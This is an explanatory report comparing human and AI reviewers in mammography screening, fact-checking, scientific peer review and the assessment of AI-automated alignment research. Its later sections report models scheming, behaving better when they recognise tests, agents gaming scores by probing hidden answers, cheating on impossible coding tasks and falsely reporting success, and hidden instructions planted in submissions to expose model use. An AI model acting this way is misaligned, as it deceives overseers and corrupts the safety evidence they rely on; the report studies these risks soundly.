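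The table combines the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the detection and workload figures in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors later diagnose, either between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one.

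| Result | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | | 44.2% lower |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

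The improvement in sensitivity does not by itself show that women benefited. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and detecting either kind raises sensitivity.

MASAI shows that the AI pipeline can replace a second radiologist for most scans. It can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than whichever does better alone, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the scans.

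Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Adding a radiologist to the AI may therefore have helped, but the intervals overlap and the figures don't include false alarms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in this trial did not see the AI's results. A high AI score sent a scan to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This resembles the last section's proposal to send disagreements to another person.

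Score-based routing also needs maintenance. When 12 British screening sites ran Google's mammography AI on current scans without acting on the results, the data differed enough from earlier data to require a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Checking the facts in AI answers

Google DeepMind tested both routing and assistance on a task closer to the work of judge models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

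The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of several online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Giving the workers those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because accuracy improved by 10.8 points on only 15% of the sentences. It is probably slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

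The routing failed on average in the later study by Shi and colleagues, which Jain also led. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for models, and they used one set of routing rules across very different tasks. The earlier study by Jain and colleagues used a single task and a confidence score that matched the AI's accuracy fairly well. Organisations should therefore expect to test a router on their own work before relying on it.

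#### Help that informs and help that misleads

Jain and colleagues also gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. This covers a case missing from the experiments in the last section, in which people see the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. These results are for individual workers on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

- With only the search results and selected quotations, workers were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.
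- With the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well, they scored about 85% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.
- With the overall verdict and a confidence score but no reasoning, they also followed the AI into its errors.
- With two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", they did about as well as without help.

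When several workers with the evidence voted on each low-confidence sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, two points more than with unaided workers. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the evidence group worked later and could include people from the earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided workers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing workers the AI's full output and its confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore be useless or harmful once they have learned the task.

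Shi and colleagues found that assistance can make people more accurate while lowering the best accuracy a combined system could reach. In one method, Gemini split each task into parts and suggested answers for people to edit. This help raised human accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the items Gemini got wrong by itself, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The best accuracy that a perfect router could reach therefore fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%. People had become more accurate mainly by agreeing with Gemini where it was right, which adds nothing to a system that already has Gemini's answer.

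In the other method, workers saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each. On one data set about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, workers who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. Workers were not randomly assigned to the groups with and without help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

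### Judgement calls without a confirmed answer

Of these studies, only MASAI could check its verdicts against later events. Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest radiologists as their standard, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. Jain and colleagues used labels from careful human raters. Shi and colleagues required labels that were at least 90% accurate, so for some of the 12.7% of items on which "only people were right", the label may be wrong and people may have made the same mistake.

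The formula for the largest gain still works for judgement calls, but it can overstate how much routing could achieve. Suppose competent people split evenly on each of 100 items, and each item's reference label comes from one of those people. If a reviewer and a model also answer at random, only the reviewer will match the label on about 25 items, and only the model on another 25. The formula gives a possible gain of 25 points, but no router could capture any of it, because nothing about an item predicts whose answer will match.

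To test whether the reviewer's apparent advantage is real, an organisation could take the items on which only the reviewer matched the label and ask new people to judge them. If the advantage is real, the new people should agree with the reviewer much more often than with the model. In the coin-toss example, they would split evenly.

Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. That holds for people as a group, but a single reviewer can misjudge what others want, and a model may predict the majority's preferences better than that reviewer does.

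The findings about assistance probably transfer better to judgement calls than the findings about routing. Anthropic's trial with analysts showed that people's answers move towards a model's verdict whether or not a correct answer exists. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict is reasonable for judgement calls too, although the model still selects the evidence. Routing by confidence is less certain to help, because a model's confidence may be low precisely where competent people disagree.

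The reduction in reading in MASAI also depended on few scans needing two readers. If a share c of items goes to two reviewers and the rest to one, the number of reviews falls by (1 − c) / 2 compared with sending every item to two. If half of an organisation's items need two reviewers, the reduction is only 25%.

Screening programmes learn of many missed cancers when patients develop symptoms, but a wrongly graded essay or a wrongly approved argument may never be looked at again. The closest substitute for this later evidence is a blind audit sample, which measures how often competent people would have decided differently but not whose decision was right.

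## Human and AI reviewers in scientific peer review

People and AI models have judged large numbers of the same scientific papers. Reviewers check for errors, where there is often a right answer, but they also decide whether a paper's question matters and whether its evidence is enough. People disagree widely on those judgements. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kim and colleagues therefore doubt that matching a committee's decision is a good test of an AI reviewer.

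### How scientists rated individual criticisms

Their own test compared single criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers. Each AI reviewer could open the manuscript, its supplementary files and its code, and could search the web, but could make at most five criticisms. The scientists, who knew the paper's subfield, answered up to three questions about each criticism:

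1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant (2), marginally significant (1) or not significant (0)?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

A "fully positive" criticism received the best answer to all three questions. For each paper, the scientists also named the best and the worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
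|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human, and the other two models' shares did not differ significantly from the best human's. The best human is a demanding standard because editors don't know in advance which reviewer will be best.

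The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers on these measures, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a handicap. A reviewer who can make only five criticisms will leave out minor ones such as typos. Human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms on average, and every minor one lowered their share of fully positive ratings. In total, the best humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author who wants as many useful criticisms as possible would still prefer the best human.

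The AI reviewers' advantage also depends on ratings of significance, which divided the scientists most. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time. Random disagreement would not favour either side, but the AI criticisms had a fixed format, with a claim followed by quotations and comments, and scientists who liked that format could have rated them higher.

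### How much another reviewer adds

Kim and colleagues measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism of the same part of it. They used a judge model to compare the criticisms in pairs and corrected the results for its errors. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI.

The sixfold gap between AI pairs and human pairs exaggerates the difference, because the match rate is the share of possible pairs of criticisms that match, and it is higher for shorter lists. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and have one in common, 1 of 16 possible pairs matches, or 6%. If they make eight each and have two in common, 2 of 64 match, or 3%, although a quarter of each reviewer's criticisms are shared in both cases. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, so length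 could explain a factor of about two.

The rest is real repetition. Two AI reviews of average length have 4.2 criticisms each. Pairing each criticism in one review with each in the other gives about 18 pairs, of which 3.7 would match. Even if some criticisms match more than one other, much of the second review repeats the first.

By contrast, the first AI reviewer repeats a human reviewer's criticisms about as often as a second human would. A second human made 25.8% of the criticisms in a given human's review, and a single AI made 27.1%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct and 48% as fully positive.

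Together, the three AI reviewers made 46.3% of a human's criticisms. If each had independently made 27.1%, the three would have made 61%. The second and third reviewers therefore added 19 percentage points, compared with the 34 that independent reviewers would have added. Three humans would probably fall short of 61% too, since some flaws are easier to see than others. Kohli's panel of judges had a low effective number of votes because the judges were not independent either, and this result shows the same problem in open-ended criticism.

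An editor who already has one AI review should therefore usually spend the next review on a person. A cheaper option is to let the same AI write more criticisms. In a later test on 78 papers, Kim and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five criticisms to fifteen. It then made 42% of the good criticisms that humans had made, up from 27%, and about 95% of its own criticisms were still correct, significant and well supported. A model rated the criticisms in that test, though its ratings had agreed with scientists' ratings about as often as scientists agreed with each other.

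### What AI reviewers get wrong

In written comments, the scientists named 260 weaknesses of the AI reviews, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 kinds. Five kinds account for 189 of them:

- The reviewer objects to something that the field treats as normal (54).
- It makes demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46).
- It says that the paper lacks something the paper contains (37).
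- It repeats the other AI reviewers (28).
- It is vague or wordy and asks for no clear change (24).

One example of the most common kind of error is a GPT-5.2 comment that a particle-physics paper lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the experiment took place at CERN, where collaborations normally keep this material internal. The expert called the comment irrelevant for this paper. Someone from another field might have found it reasonable, so a human checking for this kind of error has to be a specialist.

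The third kind is much easier to check. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over eight lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way agents summarise long material when it fills their context window, which loses details. An author can refute the criticism by pointing to the passage, and a second program could search for the passage before anyone sends the review.

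The scientists also named 132 strengths. The most common were attention to statistics and method (45) and reading the submitted code (28). GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its program and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the central formula the authors had used. The expert admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. These comments suggest giving the AI the statistics, the code and the consistency checks, and asking a specialist how much each objection matters in the field.

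### The AAAI-26 pilot

At the AAAI conference, authors and committee members compared AI and human reviews during a real selection process. Each of the 22,977 papers received human reviews and one AI review, which was labelled as such and gave no score or recommendation. The AI system assessed each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. Biswas and colleagues put the cost at less than $1 per paper.

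The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on nine criteria from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six. They led most in finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Human reviews did better at not overemphasising minor issues (0.38), avoiding technical errors of their own (0.22) and avoiding unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

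The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Biswas and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in a separate test. They had one model insert flaws into published papers, producing 783 altered versions, and a second model check whether the AI reviews mentioned them. The review system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Its significance stage had caught 53%, so the system left out some of these flaws when it compiled the final review.

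The complaint at AAAI is compatible with the Nature-family study, in which scientists rated AI criticisms as more significant than human ones. The scientists judged whether a criticism concerned an important part of the paper, while the complaint was about judging the importance of the paper itself. A reviewer can find a serious flaw in an experiment without knowing whether the field needed the experiment.

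Review scores show a similar limit. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models score 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, split equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and papers chosen for talks, a higher distinction. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none scored the talks significantly higher than the posters. The median human score rose from 5.3 for posters to 6.5 for talks. Human scores have an advantage in this comparison because the organisers used them to choose the talks. However, the organisers also used them to decide which papers to accept, and the models' scores did distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

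Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded to the AAAI survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 55.6% said it had not. These answers may understate the AI's influence, since when analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated an agent's arguments, they rarely mentioned the agent. In the same AAAI survey, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have found hard to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

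### AI feedback on human reviews

A model can also help a human reviewer without reviewing the paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send the reviewer private suggestions. It pointed out vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It did not propose new criticisms, and the reviewer could ignore the suggestions.

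The system commented on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They used an estimated 12,222 suggestions, or about 18% of those they received. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. But those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to the typical recipient.

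The feedback had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others. The trial therefore shows that feedback can make reviews clearer, but not that it leads to better decisions.

This design protects the reviewer's independence fairly well, because the person forms a view first and the model never gives a verdict on the paper. The model's wording can still end up in the review. One reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on image classification. After the feedback, the reviewer added two questions copied word for word from the AI's suggestion, which the authors would have read as the reviewer's own.

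### AI text in human reviews

Many reviewers also use models on their own initiative. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper on journals in management research, calls hidden and unregulated use "shadow AI". In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied all 75,800 reviews of papers at ICLR 2026, which allowed reviewers to use models. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated.

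AI-generated reviews of different papers were slightly more alike than other reviews, with an average textual similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the conference's own reviews. Some of this similarity comes from stock phrasing. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase in the conference's reviews reached 1%.

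Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted decisions better than AI scores across 8,015 papers that each had at least one human and one AI-generated review. If one accepted and one rejected paper are drawn at random, the average human score ranks the accepted one higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score does so 71% of the time. The comparison favours humans in two ways. Most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The committee also saw the scores before deciding, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

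Baumann and colleagues mainly argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out, while AI models share errors that authors can exploit. A trick that impresses one human reviewer may not work on the next. When a model rewrote papers without adding any research, for about 25 cents each, their scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. The gain appeared with AI reviewers from two companies.

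#### A ban and its effects

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether banning AI use in reviews changes the outcome at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. One policy banned all use of language models in reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not for evaluation. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban.

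The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of six. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Scores were also practically the same in a second comparison, between randomly assigned reviewers of the same 940 papers.

In an anonymous survey, 165 of 732 reviewers who were banned from using a model (22.5%) said they had used one anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the submitted files that made a model insert particular phrases into its output. These phrases exposed model use in about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible. A text detector classed only 52% of a sample of reviews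 under the ban as human-written, which suggests far wider use. That figure is less reliable than the survey's because detectors make mistakes, but the survey may undercount use, since people can be reluctant to admit breaking a rule.

The trial therefore measured the effect of a policy, and AI use itself may have a larger effect. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed how reviewers wrote only those 13 reviews in every 100, AI use could have shifted each of their scores by up to about half a point, because the confidence interval for the average score difference extends to about 0.07 points. If the policy changed more people's behaviour, as the survey suggests, the largest possible shift would be smaller.

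Averages also can't show whether reviewers have become less independent. If reviewers consult the same model, they may all score some papers too high and others too low. The average stays the same, but two reviewers of one paper will more often make the same mistake.

#### What remains of independence

ICML papers had about four reviews each. If 22.5% of reviewers under the ban used a model and were spread evenly across papers, about 64% of papers under the ban had at least one such reviewer and 22% had at least two. Most use did little harm to judgement. Of all the reviewers who used a model, 74% had it edit or polish their own text. But 67% used it to understand the paper, and a model's misreading can pass from its summary into several reviews. One respondent admitted to having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

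*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured whether reviewers now find the same problems. A model extracted the criticisms from each review and grouped those that described the same problem. Overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. In ICLR reviews from the same stage of the process, overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Writing style has little effect on this measure, though it does affect comparisons of whole texts. When Gusev had a model polish or rewrite older human reviews, overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

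Reviewers of the same paper still mostly report different problems. In 2027, three reviews contained an average of 19.0 distinct problems, at 7.3 problems per review. That is equivalent to 2.6 reviews with no overlap, down from 2.8 in 2026. The third review added 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1 in 2026.

AI use seems to explain part of the rise in overlap between reviews. Among reviews of the same paper, two that a detector flagged as AI-generated or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones in 2026–2027. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, which a detector would miss, or the papers may have had more obvious flaws. Only models judged whether two reviews raised the same problem, and they could all make the same mistakes.

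When an organisation uses people to check a judge model, a "human" audit written with that model's help will make the judge look too accurate. The studies in this section have the same weakness. The Nature-family study uses human reviews of papers published up to October 2025, and some of the later reviews may contain criticisms from AI, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. ICML's experience suggests that banning AI is not enough to keep an audit independent. Auditors working under supervision, or on material they cannot paste into a model, would give better evidence.

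### The dispute over which reviews are better

People who think AI reviews are already better than the average human review can cite the Nature-family ratings and the AAAI survey. They can also cite the journal *NEJM AI*, which used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers for clinical trials its editors already expected to accept. According to the Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on AI alignment, the models found design flaws and statistical anomalies that some human reviewers had missed.

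In an October post, *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) disputes the claim that AI reviews beat the average human review, which many people had made in response to an earlier complaint. Li found about 20 studies, many of which used a model to judge the reviews. This is a poor test if models make similar judgments. One study asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to assess scientific depth. Another planted errors in reports of clinical trials to see whether reviewers would spot them, which Li accepts AI is good at. Only a handful asked authors or reviewers what they thought of the reviews. In one of these, by Lemberger and others, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

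Li mainly objects that no study has tested AI reviews in a realistic review cycle. At most journals, authors must answer every point a reviewer makes. Authors at AAAI could respond to the AI review but did not have to, so a long list of minor complaints was little burden to them. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points on one paper. An author who must answer them all loses time on each one, and ratings of a review's quality don't measure that time.

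The objection is fair, and the main trials do not resolve it. ICLR 2025 tested feedback to reviewers, and ICML tested rules about AI use. Two experiments planned for 2026 would not resolve it either. NeurIPS plans to randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, plans to show authors the AI reviews only after they have responded to the human ones.

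Li's objection is weaker against short AI reviews. In the Nature-family study, which limited each review to five criticisms, AI reviews contained fewer than one incorrect criticism on average. A trial could test the objection directly by requiring authors to answer such a review and recording how long they took and what they changed.

The two sides are also partly comparing different things. Li wants expert human review, free of AI influence, to remain essential, but supports automatic AI feedback on human reviews. Few of the studies that favour AI reviewers propose removing human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues and the Nature-family researchers both recommend using AI alongside them.

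### Showing the AI report last

Editors who want both human and AI reviews have to decide who sees which report, and when. The Alignment journal plans to show human reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own first report. Journals commonly withhold other human reviewers' reports until the same point, also to keep reviewers from anchoring on someone else's opinion. For the AI reports, the journal's organisers are considering specialised services that charge about $30 per report, since reviewers can easily get an ordinary chatbot's opinion themselves.

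Because of the delay, reviewers will already have spent hours on a paper without knowing about any serious problem the AI report raises. The journal is developing another tool that could prevent some of this wasted work by looking for problems before a paper goes to reviewers. The tool is meant to find errors that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake, and leaves people to judge how important a paper is.

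Reviewers may also have consulted a model before writing their first report, because the journal does not intend to forbid it. Its organisers think a ban would be unenforceable and probably undesirable, and they prefer to rely on reputation and disclosure. A chatbot could therefore still influence a reviewer's first report, even though the plan keeps the journal's own AI report from doing so.

If editors collect a reviewer's first report before sharing the AI's, they can compare it with the final report and see which criticisms the reviewer added, dropped or softened. Frequent changes would show that the AI report influences reviewers, but not whether it improves their reviews. A lack of changes would be harder to interpret, because a reviewer may have already used a similar model and found little new in the journal's AI report.

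## Reviewing alignment research done by AI

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude already writes almost all of Anthropic's alignment research code and can run standard experiments mostly on its own. Developers will use some of this research to decide whether their next model is safe to release, so an error that a reviewer misses could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

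In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a common plan for automating alignment research. Under this plan, AI agents and people together study whether the next model is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the developer releases that model, which then helps study its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

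The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set both possibilities aside. They argue that even agents with no hidden goal could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong:

1. A safety assessment depends on judgements that people cannot reliably check.
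2. Agents that learn from human approval will make errors in these judgements that people do not notice.
3. Such errors will be harder to spot than the errors in human research.
4. Experience cannot safely correct them, because the first sign of a mistake may be a dangerous model in use.
5. Agents therefore have to make these judgements well the first time, and no existing method reliably trains them to do so.

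### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help, because they tend to make the same mistake. Most physicists of the 19th century believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and a larger panel of physicists would have agreed. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

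Science can survive such mistakes if later results expose them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, points out that safety research may lack this protection. A company that wants an AI to make money can test it with a simulated trading account, then a real one, and learn from its losses. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous superintelligence by releasing it to see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests are available, but like drug tests in a petri dish, they may not measure what matters.

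Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy ones. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response. A reviewer can confirm that the code runs without learning whether these were good choices.

### The judgements behind a safety assessment

Researchers cannot directly measure how an advanced model would behave if it had the power to do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts what the model would do with that power.

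A model that recognises it is being tested, for example, may behave better than it otherwise would. Leike reports early signs of this. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned, and Leike concludes that the effect on the company's measurements is fairly small. That may be right, but it is a fuzzy judgement about a proxy, and it might not hold for a stronger model.

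The assessment also has to combine many results whose errors may be correlated. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and earlier measurements found that even models from different companies share a substantial portion of their mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases, and studies often use the same methods and assumptions. An assessment can therefore be wrong even if every study in it reports its own uncertainty correctly.

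#### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and nobody has noticed.

In an invented example, a reviewer thinks before reading the papers that the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each paper would have a favourable result 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for an unsafe one, so each favourable result doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the results are independent, ten favourable ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the reviewer can be 99.9% confident that the model is safe.

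Now suppose that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not the model is safe. If it is wrong, the tests cannot tell the difference, and even an unsafe model gets a favourable result 80% of the time. The papers then multiply the odds by only:

1 / (q + (1 − q) / 2ⁿ) = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,024) = 9.9

Here q is the chance that the theory is wrong and n is the number of papers. The reviewer should be 90.8% confident that the model is safe. The remaining 9.2% chance that it is unsafe is more than ninety times the 0.1% that the reviewer would get by treating the papers as independent.

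| Favourable papers | Confidence if independent | Confidence if the shared theory may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90.9% |

Ninety more papers based on the same theory would lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 9.2% to 9.1%. One paper of the same quality that did not rely on the theory would lower it to 4.8%. If testing the theory cut the chance that it is wrong to 1%, the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to 1.1%. Reviewers should therefore spend their time looking for assumptions the papers share, because they might check the ten papers one by one and find nothing wrong with any of them.

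The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is also hard to judge. Given the same ten papers, a reviewer who put the figure at 1% would be 98.9% confident that the model is safe, and one who put it at 30% would be 76.9% confident.

Reviewers who distrust AI research might instead give each paper less weight. If they multiplied the odds by 1.26 for each result rather than by 2, ten papers would make them about 91% confident, which is nearly right. But a hundred papers would still multiply the odds by more than ten billion. Capping the papers' combined weight would work better, though someone would have to decide where to set the cap.

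Real evidence is more complicated than this example. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but reviewers can only map the dependencies they have noticed.

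### Why reviewers might miss more AI errors

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 70. If training removes 60 of those 70, the work improves, but reviewers now notice only 10 of the remaining 40. They may also trust the agent more because they see fewer mistakes.

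Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. In a real experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. The experiment shows that AI errors can be unexpected, but it does not show that people cannot find them, since the researchers did discover these tricks.

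Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them, which pressures reviewers to hurry and gives them more dependencies to track. If agents start to design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it. Eventually, a proof of safety might rest on concepts that no person understands, so human reviewers could not check it.

These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The most direct test of the argument would be to compare how many errors reviewers miss in safety research done by AI and by humans, at similar difficulty, and nobody has done this yet.

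### Who should make the judgement

The price of human review hardly matters for a safety assessment, because developers release few major models and a wrong approval could be catastrophic. Even a slightly more accurate reviewer would be worth months of expert pay. But the cost rule still requires knowing which reviewer is more accurate. Nobody can measure how often human or AI reviewers err on these judgements, which have no confirmed answers, so assigning a person could make the decision better or worse.

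Biases that models share would do the most harm in these judgements. If agents write the research, select the best and combine the results, one mistaken belief can survive all three steps. The selection may also favour AI work, since models have preferred their own research to better human work. But people's judgement is also unreliable here, and human auditors cannot catch mistakes that they share with the model.

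A person who is no more accurate than a model can still help by making different mistakes. Suppose a developer releases a system only if two reviewers approve it, and each reviewer alone would approve 20% of unsafe systems. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between a person and a model, and 0.60 between two models. At those correlations, a person and a model would both approve 10.6% of unsafe systems, compared with 13.6% for two models. Requiring two approvals would also delay more safe systems than requiring one, but that is a smaller harm if a wrong approval is catastrophic.

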